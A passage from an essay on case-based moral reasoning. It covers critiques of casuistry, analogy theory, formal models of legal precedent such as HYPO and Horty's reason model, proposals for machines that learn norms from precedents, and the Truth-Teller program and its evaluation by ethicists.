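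The comparison gives "excessive burden" a concrete meaning. But it persuaded the staff because they already agreed that futility and pain could outweigh parental authority. The boy's parents, who were hoping for a miracle, evidently did not agree.

Arras's main criticism is that casuistry depends on such agreement. There can be a Roman Catholic casuistry, an Orthodox Jewish one or even one for a single hospital unit, each with its own paradigms. Common law judges have the authority to settle disputes, and precedents bind later courts, but moral debate in a mixed society has no such authority. Michael Walzer, for instance, interprets American public health programmes as a commitment to provide care according to need. Arras shares his politics but points out that the programmes could equally be read as grudging exceptions to a free market.

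A community's paradigm cases may reflect its prejudices, and casuistry will then only refine those prejudices. Comparing a case with the nearest precedent can also hide larger questions. If public insurance already pays for dialysis and open-heart surgery, heart transplants look similar, and the casuist may never ask whether paying for transplants will take money from care that helps more people.

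Casuists can reply that their rivals do no better. Philosophers disagree about justice too, and for centuries people who believed in equal respect did not extend it to women. A society's own values can also be grounds for criticizing it, as when Martin Luther King Jr. appealed to white racists as a fellow Christian. In 1986 Justice Harry Blackmun argued from decisions on contraception, abortion and pornography in the home that laws against homosexual conduct were unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court came to agree seventeen years later.

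These replies answer the charge of prejudice better than they answer the dilemma. Arras notes that Blackmun also relied on a principle of individual liberty like John Stuart Mill's, so Blackmun's dissent is a poor example of reasoning from cases alone. Jonsen himself later allowed principles to guide judgment, not just summarize past verdicts.

### Middle-level principles that supply the factors

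In Strong's five-step method, principles help the reasoner find the factors. In *Critiques of casuistry and why they are mistaken* (1999), Strong addresses the objection that casuists reach different conclusions when they choose different paradigms. He proposes comparing the case with at least two paradigms, whereas Jonsen used one paradigm and a series of other cases. A reasoner using Strong's method would have to consider both the brain-dead donor and the fetus, and could not win the argument by leaving one out.

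This makes it harder to choose precedents selectively, but the newborn still lies between two paradigms. The principles may not settle its place, because they too need interpretation. In the 1994 article *Principles and Particularity*, Arras considers the principle that doctors should act in the best interests of a severely impaired newborn. Someone who values life as such will think survival is in the child's interests. Someone who counts only pleasure and pain will look at different factors, and someone concerned with human dignity may stop treatment even if the child feels no pain. All three can endorse the principle and still disagree about which precedents are similar.

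In answer, Strong accepts that case-based reasoning relies partly on principles. Cases also contribute, because a principle that urgent need can excuse a broken promise does not specify how urgent the need must be. Comparison with paradigms can help determine that.

### Trained perception

Particularists hold that a competent judge can see which features matter without consulting a principle. Kellogg quotes Dancy's example of a father who tells his child not to take a neighbour's flowers because that would be stealing. According to Dancy, the father is not applying the principle that stealing is wrong. He is drawing the child's attention to what is most salient here, which is that the flowers are the neighbour's.

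Training changes what people find similar. Medin and colleagues report a 1981 study by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser in which novices tended to sort physics problems by surface features and experts by underlying principles. This supports the idea of trained perception, but it is awkward for particularists, because the experts had learned to see which principles applied.

Kellogg argues that salience comes partly from settled practice. He imagines a driver, Ms Quickly, who collides with a lorry at an early roundabout, before there are rules about who goes first. Her barrister can argue that she was late for church and that the lorry was carrying scandalous books, and the other barrister can mention that she is rich. After enough accidents, drivers settle on giving way to traffic already in the roundabout, and these arguments become irrelevant. The example shows that people can settle what is relevant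 without deducing it from a theory. It suits traffic better than transplants, though, because any clear rule would prevent many collisions, while a settled practice of taking hearts from anencephalic newborns would not show that the practice was right.

A perceptual account must also explain degrees of similarity, since casuists claim that one precedent is closer than another. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini doubts that Dancy's theory can do this. Guarini treats contributory standards as attempts to state the dimensions along which cases can be more or less alike. Without such standards, two experienced judges who see the newborn differently can do little more than ask each other to look again.

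### Shared relations

In *Structure‐Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner explains more explicitly how people find the right likeness in an analogy. Her theory distinguishes attributes, which describe one thing, from relations, which connect two or more. "Yellow" is an attribute and "revolves around" is a relation. Someone who compares an atom to the solar system means that electrons revolve around a nucleus as planets revolve around the sun, whatever their colours. When asked why a cloud is like a sponge, five-year-olds typically answer that both are round and fluffy, while adults typically say that both hold water and give it back.

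To interpret an analogy, people match the relations in the two situations and then pair the objects that play the same roles. They prefer connected systems of relations to isolated matches, a preference that Gentner calls systematicity. The promise cases line up as follows:

| Role | Hospital trip | Road accident | Better invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a promise | the woman | her brother | her cousin |
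| Loses by it | the friend with the van | the dinner host | the friend who is moving |
| Needs urgent help | the sister | the crash victim | nobody |
| Reason for breaking it | to help the sister | to help the victim | to enjoy something better |

The hospital trip matches the accident in every row, although one case involves a van and the other a dinner. It matches the invitation only in the first two rows. These comparisons explain why counting surface details picked the wrong precedent, without needing a formula that weighs each detail.

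Two cases can share a structure and still differ morally. Suppose a man misses his friend's dinner because a bank robber urgently needs a getaway driver. He breaks a promise, leaving his host worse off, to help someone in urgent need. The case has the same structure as the road accident, but the verdict should be the opposite. We could distinguish the two by adding the relation between the robber and the bank's customers, but we would add it because we already know that it matters. Attributes, such as whether a patient is conscious, can also matter morally.

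The theory's rules depend on the form of a representation and not on its subject matter, so they cannot correct a representation that omits something important. They find two good matches for the newborn's case: organ donation, in which surgeons take an organ from one body to save another person, and the fetal research, in which scientists shorten one life to benefit others. Gentner (2025) reports in *Analogy* that researchers generally agree that analogy involves aligning relations in this way. They agree about how people draw analogies, which does not settle which analogies justify a moral verdict.

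### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for a state in which a person's principles and judgments about cases support each other. She starts with her considered judgments, which are those she is most confident about, such as the judgment that slavery is wrong. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she may revise either. According to Arras, critics used this idea against Beauchamp and the philosopher James Childress, whose influential textbook seemed to derive verdicts from principles without revising the principles in light of judgments about cases. Beauchamp and Childress then adopted reflective equilibrium as their method.

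The same process can test a claim about relevance, and either the claim or our verdict on a case may need revising. Suppose we propose that someone's urgent need excuses a broken promise. The road accident supports this, but the getaway driver is a counterexample, so we restrict the claim to needs that it is permissible to meet. The revised claim may then lead us to reconsider an old verdict, such as a family's judgement that an uncle was wrong to miss a wedding to sit with a dying neighbour.

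People who begin with different judgments may still reach different equilibria. Arras makes a related criticism of David DeGrazia, who hoped that specification could replace intuitive balancing. Arras objects that anyone who adds detail to a principle must already have weighed the considerations that call for it. Reflective equilibrium therefore does not guarantee one verdict on the newborn. It still seems the most convincing of these answers, because it explains how a claim about relevance can turn out to be wrong. Casuists can accept it only if they agree that a principle can overturn a verdict on a case, which the more radical of them deny.

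### How the description of a case affects the verdict

All of these methods start from a description, and whoever writes it has to leave things out. Arras complains that health professionals defined most cases in the bioethics literature and that the descriptions rarely exceeded a few paragraphs. In a typical one, a Mr. Jones, who has HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis, keeps leaving his hospital room. The description omits his reason for leaving. Without it, the question seems to be whether the staff may lock him in, and the relevant precedents seem to concern liberty and public health. But if he leaves because he is lonely, for instance, the hospital might do better to find him safe company, and the closest precedents may concern neglected patients.

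The description of a precedent matters just as much, because the precedent's lesson depends on which facts the reader selects. In 1976 a New Jersey court decided the case of Karen Quinlan, a woman in a persistent vegetative state on a mechanical respirator. Her case later became a central precedent for that of Claire Conroy, who had severe dementia and a feeding tube. Arras observes that Quinlan's case gives little support for removing Conroy's tube if the vegetative state and respirator were crucial, but much more if the bleak prognosis and the burdens of treatment were.

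Arras recommends studying real cases in sequence, using long descriptions that include the perspectives of everyone involved. This helps human readers, who can also ask for more information. A program that compares coded cases has only the features its makers supply, and it cannot ask for more unless someone builds in that ability.

Choosing the features means judging which ones are relevant. Tversky acknowledged that people first extract a limited set of relevant features from what they know, and his formula applies only after that. The coder must also decide whether each feature is present. Someone has to judge that the sister's illness is urgent before recording "urgent need" for the hospital trip. A coder who records that a doctor "killed" a patient by disconnecting a ventilator, rather than "let the patient die", takes a side in a moral argument.

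Even giving two cases the same feature requires a comparison. The crash victim and the sister share "urgent need" only because someone has judged that an injury at the roadside and a sudden illness are alike in the way that matters. *On the similarity of features*, a critique of Tversky's model, argues more generally that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can first define the features independently of context and then calculate similarity from them.

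Training a neural network can shift some of the work of deciding which similarities matter from the coder to the people who supply the verdicts. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) describes a network that forms a similarity space from cases marked permissible or impermissible. Guarini interprets the space as structured by implicit reasons, although the network cannot state them. Such a network still cannot respond to a feature that nobody coded, and a program that compares written descriptions depends on what the writer chose to mention.

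## Formal models of how a precedent binds

An earlier decision limits what later courts may decide, a constraint that moralists do not face when they compare cases. In the 1980s researchers in AI and law began to model reasoning from precedent in programs, and later in formal logic. They listed the features that matter in one area of law and worked out what a verdict on one combination of features implies for another, rather than looking for a general measure of similarity.

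### HYPO

Kevin Ashley's program HYPO handles American trade secret disputes, in which one company (the plaintiff) accuses another (the defendant) of taking its secrets. *Compare and Contrast, A Test of Expertise* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) explains how the program compares cases, and Ashley's 1990 book gives the full account.

HYPO uses a library of dimensions to identify which facts are relevant. Each dimension links a group of facts to the side they help. It has conditions for when it applies, a fact that can vary, and a direction, meaning which side benefits as that fact changes. The Disclose-Secrets dimension, for example, applies when the plaintiff told outsiders about the secret, and the plaintiff's position weakens as the number of outsiders rises. When a case meets only some of a dimension's conditions, the program records a near miss.

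Ashley and Rissland demonstrate the program on a dispute from 1971. Crown Industries had developed a power pack for automatic doors and complained that a competitor, Kawneer, had used its secrets. But Crown had sold the pack to five shops and had disclosed details to a third party and to Kawneer itself. HYPO retrieved the stored cases that shared dimensions with this one and arranged them by how much they shared. The closest cases that did not depend on a near miss counted as "most on point". Kawneer had two of these, *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana*, and Crown had none. The program then produced an argument in three steps:

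1. For Kawneer, it cited *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana*, in which the plaintiffs had also disclosed their secrets and had lost.
2. For Crown, it distinguished *Midland-Ross*, because the plaintiff there had told 100 outsiders and Crown had told only a handful. It also offered a counterexample, *Data General*, in which the plaintiff had told 6,000 outsiders and still won.
3. For Kawneer again, it distinguished *Data General*, because the outsiders in that case had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's had not.

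HYPO also suggests changes to the facts that would help one side. If the outsiders in Crown's case had agreed to secrecy, *Data General* would share two dimensions with the dispute and *Midland-Ross* only one. *Data General* would then be the most on-point case, and Crown would have a much better argument than its opponent.

The program orders precedents by inclusion. One precedent is closer than another if it shares with the new case everything the other does, and something more. Unlike Tversky's formula, this method requires no choice of weights, but it leaves many pairs of precedents unordered. Suppose the hospital trip shares only an urgent need with the road accident, and only a serious loss to the other party with the cousin's better invitation. Neither precedent is more on point, so a program like HYPO would offer one to each side.

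The court in the real Crown case also relied on *Midland-Ross*, which is encouraging, but this is one example that the program's makers chose. HYPO can find the best precedent for each side, but it leaves the user to decide whether either one settles the case.

### When an old verdict settles a new case

Later work mostly describes cases by factors, which are simpler than dimensions. A factor is either present or absent, and it always favours the same side. Ashley's student Vincent Aleven used factors in CATO, a program he built to teach law students to argue from cases.

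The simplest account of binding precedent uses *a fortiori* reasoning: if a weaker case won, a stronger one must win too. John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, made this idea precise, and *When Precedents Clash* (2024) gives a formula for it. Let *X* be the factors of the precedent and *Y* those of the new case. Let *F*⁺ be all the factors that favour the precedent's verdict and *F*⁻ all those that oppose it. The precedent binds the new case if

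*X* ∩ *F*⁺ ⊆ *Y* ∩ *F*⁺ and *Y* ∩ *F*⁻ ⊆ *X* ∩ *F*⁻

A precedent binds a new case if that case has every factor that supported the old verdict and adds no new factor against that verdict.

Suppose the brother who stopped at the road accident also phoned his host to say he would miss dinner. His case has two factors for excusing him, the emergency and the warning, and one against, the promise. Another man stops at an accident, but his phone is flat. His case lacks the warning, so by this test the brother's case does not bind it. The test seems too weak if everyone excused the brother because of the emergency and thought the phone call was only a courtesy. It cannot take this into account because it ignores the reason for the verdict.

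### The reason model

Horty's reason model adds the missing reason. It builds on a theory by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, and Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022), sets out the definitions. A case consists of its factors *X*, a verdict *s*, and a reason *R*, which is a set of factors in *X* that all favour *s*. By giving *R* as the reason, the judge implies that *R* outweighs everything on the losing side. The case therefore ranks some reasons above others. For any set *U* of factors on the losing side and any set *V* on the winning side,

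*U* < *V* if and only if *U* ⊆ *X* and *R* ⊆ *V*

Every losing reason in a precedent ranks below the winning reason, and below any larger set of reasons that includes the winning one. A collection of precedents is consistent if it never ranks each of two reasons above the other. If the collection is consistent, a judge may reach a particular decision in a new case, for a particular reason, only if adding that decision and reason would keep the collection consistent.

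In the brother's case the factors are a promise, an emergency and a warning. The verdict is that he may break the promise, and the reason is the emergency, so the case ranks the emergency above the promise. The case of the man with the flat phone has only a promise and an emergency. A judge could condemn him only by citing the promise, which would rank the promise above the emergency and contradict the precedent. The brother's case therefore binds this one, as it should, even though this one has no warning.

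The hospital trip has a further factor in favour of keeping the promise, the serious loss to the friend with the van.

| Verdict on the hospital trip | Reason given | Ranking this would add | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | promise | emergency < promise | No |
| Keep the promise | promise and serious loss | emergency < promise and serious loss | Yes |
| Break the promise | emergency | promise and serious loss < emergency | Yes |

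The brother's host suffered no serious loss, so the precedent doesn't settle how an emergency weighs against a promise and a serious loss together. A judge may therefore distinguish it and tell the woman to help her friend, as long as the friend's loss is part of the reason. The judge may instead excuse her. Either decision becomes a precedent that binds judges in the next case with the same three factors.

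The one-layer network described earlier gave the hospital trip the same score as the accident because nothing in its training concerned a serious loss. The reason model does better because it identifies the case as one that the precedents leave open, but it does not help to choose between the two verdicts. A casuist would add that the trip is still closer to the accident than to the invitation, but the model only rules decisions out and does not measure closeness.

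According to *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), the *a fortiori* test is a special case of the reason model in which the reason for each verdict includes every factor that favoured it.

Lawyers more often describe distinguishing as a change to a rule. On this view, the brother's case creates the rule "an emergency excuses a broken promise", and a judge who condemns the woman adds "unless the other party would lose a great deal". But it is hard to see how a rule constrains later judges if they may rewrite it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, drawing on A. W. B. Simpson, answered that they may only narrow the rule, and that the narrower rule must still give the old verdict in the old cases. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty proved that a model of constraint based on such changes to rules is equivalent to one based on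 ranked reasons. This helps justify Raz's two conditions, because a judge who obeys them is respecting the earlier rankings. Rigoni (2014) defends theories like Horty's and Lamond's, arguing that they explain distinguishing, which strict rule-based theories ignore.

The equivalence partly supports particularism and partly counts against it. A judge can work from precedents without stating a rule beforehand, but the precedents can always be rewritten as rules with exceptions. These rules are only as long as the record of cases requires, and each new distinction may lengthen them.

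### Precedents that conflict

Real collections of verdicts are rarely consistent. Suppose the woman's family once condemned an aunt who missed a dinner because of an emergency, on the grounds that she had promised to come. In the aunt's case the promise outweighed the emergency, but in the brother's case the reverse held. A requirement that later decisions leave the collection consistent would rule out every decision, on any subject, because the old conflict would remain.

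Canavotto develops Horty's suggestion that a new decision need only avoid adding a *new* conflict. This rule changes the outcome of the hospital trip, so that the woman must help her friend. To excuse her, a judge would have to rank the promise and the serious loss together below the emergency. But the aunt's case ranks the emergency below the promise alone, and so also below the promise and the loss together. Excusing the woman would therefore create a new conflict. In effect, the aunt's case binds *a fortiori*, while a judge can still distinguish the brother's.

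Canavotto proves that this test always allows at least one verdict and never requires two opposite ones. It is also practical to compute. With ten factors on each side, a program that compared every pair of opposing reasons would make 2²⁰ (1,048,576) comparisons. Canavotto's shortcut uses only the reasons and facts in the precedents, and with 100 precedents for each side it needs at most 300 comparisons.

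Tolerating a conflict suits a court that cannot reopen old cases, but the family could decide that it had been unfair to the aunt. Reflective equilibrium favors such a revision, whereas the formal test treats both verdicts as equally good. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) uses the dates of decisions and the hierarchy of courts to determine which precedents apply. In criticizing the casuists, Arras pointed out that moral judgment has no such hierarchy.

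### Norms built one decision at a time

In 2022 Canavotto and Horty proposed that machines could acquire norms in this way. They were dissatisfied with systems that learn norms from data, because it is unclear what such systems have learned and how to make their decisions intelligible. A summary of the research, by then joint work with Eric Pacuit, appears in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) and calls the approach a hybrid. People supply verdicts and reasons for particular situations, and the reason model determines what follows for others. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023) describes this way of building up norms as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". One possible application is a robot childminder.

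Horty's (2025) book on common law reasoning gives a household example of how a precedent might bind. Emma, who is nine, has done her chores and homework but has not finished her dinner. She asks her mother, Jo, if she can stay up to watch television, and Jo agrees because Emma is now nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks his father, Jack, for the same permission. Max has also done his chores and not finished his dinner, but Jack refuses because Max has not done his homework. Max protests that children of nine or over may stay up. Jack can answer that Jo ranked being nine above an unfinished dinner, but that nobody had compared being nine with unfinished homework.

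Suppose a robot is in charge on the third evening, when Emma has done her chores but not her homework. Letting her stay up would mean ranking her age and her chores above her unfinished homework, and Jack ranked them the other way when he decided Max's case. The robot must refuse, although neither parent has ever refused Emma, and it can cite Max's case to explain why. If Emma's grandmother were visiting, and the parents counted that as a reason to stay up, the precedents would not settle the question. The robot could then ask a parent, whose answer would become another precedent.

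This approach has a great advantage over a trained classifier, because anyone can trace a decision back to the cases behind it. But it is still a proposal, and in 2023 Canavotto was describing open questions and work in progress. One difficulty is that the outcome can depend on the order of decisions. If Jo had been the first to deal with unfinished homework, she might have been lenient, and Jack would then have had to follow her. Horty accepts that another procedure might do as well, but defends this one as a sensible way for people with different priorities to arrive at a shared ranking.

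Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah's remark that a system of precedent requires judges to follow some decisions "they do not agree with". Courts follow such decisions for the sake of predictability and equal treatment. A person making up her own mind about a promise has much less reason to follow a precedent she thinks is wrong. A robot childminder is more like the court, since the parents want it to apply their priorities rather than form its own.

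One later project, led by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis, takes up parts of the idea. According to the Vienna science fund WWTF, it aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions. The consistency test would add a check that is missing from systems that only show past cases to a language model. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that the recorded verdicts of similar cases shifted the models' close decisions towards those verdicts, while in two models the facts of those cases had the opposite effect.

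### What the model takes for granted

The reason model starts from a list of factors and has no means of checking it. The model is still of some use against the dilemma of relevance, because it formalizes the answer that precedents determine how much a feature matters once something else has established that it matters. But it cannot be applied to the dispute over the newborn with anencephaly until the two sides agree on the list.

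*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) looks for legal factors inside language models. If it finds them, this may save people some of the work of coding cases by hand. It would show which features a model responds to, but people would still have to judge whether those are the right ones.

Factors are also cruder than HYPO's dimensions because they have no degrees. HYPO could distinguish a plaintiff who told 100 outsiders from one who told a handful. In the promise example, a heart attack and a sprained wrist may both count as an "emergency", and the precedent then applies equally to both. Horty's 2025 book extends the reason model to features that come in degrees, although he found that this required further refining the ranking of reasons.

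The model also assumes that adding a factor to a reason never weakens the reason, which is not obvious. For example, a friend who missed dinner may have two excuses that are each convincing alone but much less convincing together. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, call this problem reason accrual and treat it separately from the question of which reasons have priority.

A more serious assumption is that every factor always favours the same side. Dancy rejected this contributory standard, and the holism of reasons implies that some factors will violate it. In one hypothetical precedent, a gang torments a dog, and everyone condemns them for the cruelty. In a second case, another gang does the same thing and enjoys it. Enjoyment normally counts in favour of an act, so a coder lists it as a factor on the gang's side. The precedent lacked this factor, so a judge may distinguish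 it and excuse the second gang because of their enjoyment, which most people would think made the act worse.

The coder could prevent this by replacing "enjoyment" with two factors, "innocent enjoyment" and "enjoyment of cruelty", one for each side. This works for the dog case, but the coder must already have noticed that enjoyment can favor either side, and must also split every other factor that can. If Dancy is right that a new context can always reverse a reason, then for any list of factors, a new case could require another split.

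### Horty's reply to holism

Horty's reply comes from default logic, a branch of logic for rules that hold unless something interferes. *Reasons as Defaults*, his 2012 book, connects each reason with such a rule. In one standard example, Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. By default, Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. If the Quaker rule has priority, we conclude that Nixon was a pacifist, but the Republican rule still supplies a reason against that conclusion.

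Priorities alone will not handle Dancy's colour-swapping drug, which leaves the red look with no weight at all as a reason to believe that the thing is red. Horty therefore also allows undercutting, in which one consideration removes another rule from the reckoning instead of outweighing it. The example then needs three rules:

- If a thing looks red, conclude that it is red.
- If you have taken the drug, set the first rule aside.
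- If a thing looks red and you have taken the drug, conclude that it is blue.

When someone has taken the drug, an object's looking red now supports only the opposite conclusion. The gang example can be treated the same way. The rule that enjoyment favours an act can have an exception for enjoying another creature's suffering, and a further rule can count that enjoyment against the act.

The same reason can thus count for a conclusion in one case and against it in another while the rules stay the same. This supports McKeever and Ridge's point that holism is compatible with general principles, and adds a logic that computes the result. Dancy's objection that the list of exceptions never ends still stands, and it matters more for a program because a program can apply only the exceptions someone has written down.

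Default logic also allows the priorities to depend on context. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains the difference between fixed and variable priorities and uses Horty's framework to design agents that learn by trial and reward. If the rules support more than one coherent set of reasons, the agent needs a policy for choosing between them, and the thesis considers two such policies.

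Horty's 2025 book shows that the reason model can be restated in default logic, which puts precedents and exceptions in one framework. Their roles still differ, because a precedent in the reason model establishes that one reason outranks another, while the model assumes which side each reason supports. A judge who condemned the second gang could say "their enjoyment counts against them", but the basic model cannot record this. For a machine to learn exceptions from cases as it learns priorities, the precedents would also have to include the judge's view of which features had lost or reversed their usual force.

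## Truth-Teller: comparisons of dilemmas rated by ethicists

Kevin Ashley built HYPO to argue about trade secrets. In the 1990s he and Bruce McLaren, both at the University of Pittsburgh, tried a similar kind of comparison on everyday moral problems. Their program, Truth-Teller, takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and writes a few paragraphs on how they are alike and how they differ. It does not decide what anyone should do, and the cases have no verdicts, so neither can serve as a precedent for the other. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, likens the program's work to the background research a lawyer might do on a question of liability.

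McLaren and Ashley started from the difficulty people have in combining abstract principles with specific cases when they reason about moral problems. Reasons fall between the two in abstraction. McLaren and Ashley hoped that comparing two cases would show whether a reason applies more strongly in one than in the other. A principle alone cannot show this, because its wording is the same for both cases.

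### How the program represents a dilemma

According to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), people enter each case into Truth-Teller as symbols, which a machine can handle more easily than ordinary language. The program cannot work from a written story.

Each case has a truth teller, who must decide whether to speak, and a truth receiver, who would hear the truth. It may also include other people whom the decision would affect. The coder connects these people using a list of about 80 relationships, which includes family, commercial and acquaintance relationships as well as broader types, such as high trust, minimal trust or authority.

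The possible actions come next. One is always to tell the truth, and another is some way of not telling it, such as lying or keeping silent. Some cases have a third. For example, Rick knows that his father is having an affair and wonders whether to tell his mother, but he could talk to his father first.

Finally, the coder attaches reasons to each action. The reasons form a tree with four main branches: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. McLaren and Ashley based these branches on Sissela Bok's book *Lying*. Every reason also has three properties: how critical its consequences are, whether it is altruistic, and whether an ethical principle supports it.

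In the paper's main example, Victor, a young lawyer with his own business, must decide whether to admit that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction a client needs. Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that Sammie, the star player, is three months over the age limit. Terry must decide whether to ignore this.

| | Victor | Terry |
|---|---|---|
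| Truth receiver | the client | the league authority |
| Reasons to tell the truth | the client's right to information as a consumer; the client's right to know that he is inexperienced; a possible future harm to the client; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | fairness to other teams under the rules; an example of honesty for the children |
| Reasons to keep silent | money for Victor; professional status for Victor | a competitive advantage for Terry and the team; sparing Sammie distress |

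Much of the moral thinking is done before Truth-Teller compares the cases. Someone has already classified both a client's right to know and the rules of baseball as matters of fairness, and decided that the coach's example to the children matters. In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, McLaren writes that ethical theories are hard to compute without "simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation". Truth-Teller avoids the choice of a theory, but every case still requires such assumptions and interpretation.

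This coding has an advantage over the reason model, in which each factor always favours the same side. In Truth-Teller, a possible harm supports telling the truth in Victor's case and keeping silent in Terry's. The program can therefore represent the reversals that Dancy's holism predicts, although the coder has to specify which side each reason supports.

### The four phases

In the first phase, alignment, the program matches the reasons, relationships and actions of the two cases. Victor's two reasons for disclosure and Terry's duty to the rules are different, but all three fall under fairness, so the program records an abstract match. It marks the example of honesty that Terry could set as a reason found only in Terry's case.

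In the second phase, qualification, the program works out how strong the reasons are. It first labels each reason within its own case. The two fairness reasons receive these labels:

| Reason | Criticality | Trust | Duty | Altruistic | Principled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victor should disclose his inexperience | average | high | high | yes | yes |
| Terry should enforce the rules | average | average | average | yes | yes |

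Victor's reason gets the higher labels for trust and duty because a client depends on a lawyer more than players on other teams depend on Terry. The program then compares the reasons across the cases. A reason *X* is stronger than a reason *Y* if either of these holds:

- *X* has higher criticality than *Y*.
- *X* is stronger than *Y* in at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle, and weaker in none of them.

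The second condition makes Victor's fairness reason stronger. Like HYPO's ordering of precedents, this rule needs no numerical weights, and it leaves some pairs of reasons unordered. If one reason involves more trust and a principle supports the other, neither is stronger.

As McLaren and Ashley word it, the rule can also rank each of two reasons above the other. Suppose you could warn a stranger that his meal contains something that may kill him, or tell an old friend that her new coat doesn't suit her. Under the rule, the reason for the warning is stronger because a life depends on it. But if the two reasons are equally altruistic and principled, the reason for the remark about the coat is also stronger, because friendship involves more trust and duty. To avoid this contradiction, a program would have to compare criticality first and stop there if the two reasons differ.

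The third phase, marshaling, selects the material for the text. The program begins by assigning the pair of cases to one of five contexts:

1. The dilemmas are comparable because they share similar reasons both for telling the truth and for not telling it.
2. The dilemmas are comparable because the possible consequences are critical in both.
3. The cases share similar reasons for one of the actions but not for the other.
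4. The dilemmas are not comparable because no reasons for the same action are similar.
5. The dilemmas are not comparable because the consequences are much more critical in one of them.

Victor and Terry belong in the first context, since both have a reason of fairness to speak and a reason of benefit to keep silent. In this context the program lists the similarities first, then gathers points for arguing that one person has the better case for telling the truth. Fairness appears in both parts, as a similarity because both people have a reason of that general type, and as a difference because the strength of the reason depends on who is dealing with whom.

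In the last phase, interpretation, the program turns this material into English. It follows a network of possible sentence types, with a separate path for each of the five contexts, and produces roughly one sentence at each step.

### The comparison of Victor and Terry

The finished text first lists the shared reasons. It then gives one argument that telling the truth has better support in Victor's case, based on the trust between lawyer and client, and four arguments that it has better support in Terry's. Terry can set an example for children. His reason for silence is weaker because the competitive advantage is probably small. His reasons for telling the truth are all principled and all altruistic, whereas Victor's hope of goodwill is neither.

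This is sensible work for a 1995 program, and the point about trust is good. But the last two arguments for Terry both depend on Victor's hope of goodwill, and it is doubtful that this helps Terry's side. Goodwill is one more reason for Victor to tell his client the truth. If he stopped caring about goodwill, he would have less reason to tell the truth, yet both arguments would disappear and his case would look stronger compared with Terry's. A selfish motive may make Victor less admirable, but the question was what he should do.

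The text also omits two considerations that the coder had entered. Victor's client might come to harm, which is a reason to speak that Terry lacks. Terry could also spare Sammie distress by staying silent, and Victor has no such reason for silence. Both considerations would have strengthened the argument that Victor has the better case for telling the truth. The program does not add up its arguments, but a reader who sees one for Victor and four for Terry may well do so.

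### The comparison of Victor and Josh

A second example compares Victor's dilemma with Josh's. Josh meets a man he recognizes from the newspaper as a murderer on the run, who has killed two of his three ex-wives. The third, Judy, is Josh's neighbour, and the man asks where she lives.

Truth-Teller puts this pair in the fifth context. Its text begins with the statement that Josh's decision is a matter of life and death, so the dilemmas are difficult to compare. It gives Josh's reasons for not telling the truth, which are the danger to Judy and the distress her murder would cause her family. It then lists Victor's reasons on both sides as far less critical, and includes no argument that either man has the better case for honesty. Truth-Teller thus organizes its text differently when the same facts about Victor are paired with a different case, which McLaren and Ashley call sensitivity to context.

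A casuist would find Josh's case useful because its stakes are so different, though it is reasonable to point out that difference first. Nearly everyone agrees that Josh may mislead the murderer (Immanuel Kant, who discussed a similar example, did not), so his case can serve as a paradigm for withholding the truth. Comparing Victor with Josh shows how little of that excuse Victor has, since nobody's life depends on his silence and he would be the one to profit from it. Paradigm cases often have clear verdicts because their stakes are high, so a program that rules out comparing cases with very different stakes will set aside some of the paradigms that Strong's procedure needs.

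### The ethicists' marks

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to mark the program's texts as they would short answers by undergraduates, ignoring clumsy prose unless it affected the substance. In the first experiment, the ethicists read 20 comparisons that Truth-Teller had written for randomly selected pairs of cases, along with one by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor. The ethicists knew that some texts came from people and some from a program, but not which or how many.

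The ethicists marked each text from 1 to 10 for reasonableness, completeness and context sensitivity. For reasonableness, 10 meant "very reasonable, sophisticated" and 1 meant "totally unreasonable, wrong-headed". In the second experiment, they read five comparisons of Victor's case with other cases, including Terry's and Josh's, and marked the five as a set.

| Average mark | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
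|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 20 random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| People, 2 texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Program, Victor against five others | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The human average combines very different scores for the two writers. One text scored 9 for reasonableness and 8.8 on the other two scales, the highest average marks in the experiment. The other must therefore have averaged about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, much closer to the program's scores. Two of the program's texts scored higher than this weaker human text on all three scales.

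McLaren and Ashley found this encouraging, but they set the best of 20 program texts against one human text about a different pair of cases, and some pairs are easier to compare than others. They acknowledged that they had too few human texts and none on the same pairs as the program's, and said that a stricter design would have been premature. They wanted to find out whether the program's work was roughly within the human range and how to improve it. They concluded that Truth-Teller was "somewhat successful" but not as good as people.

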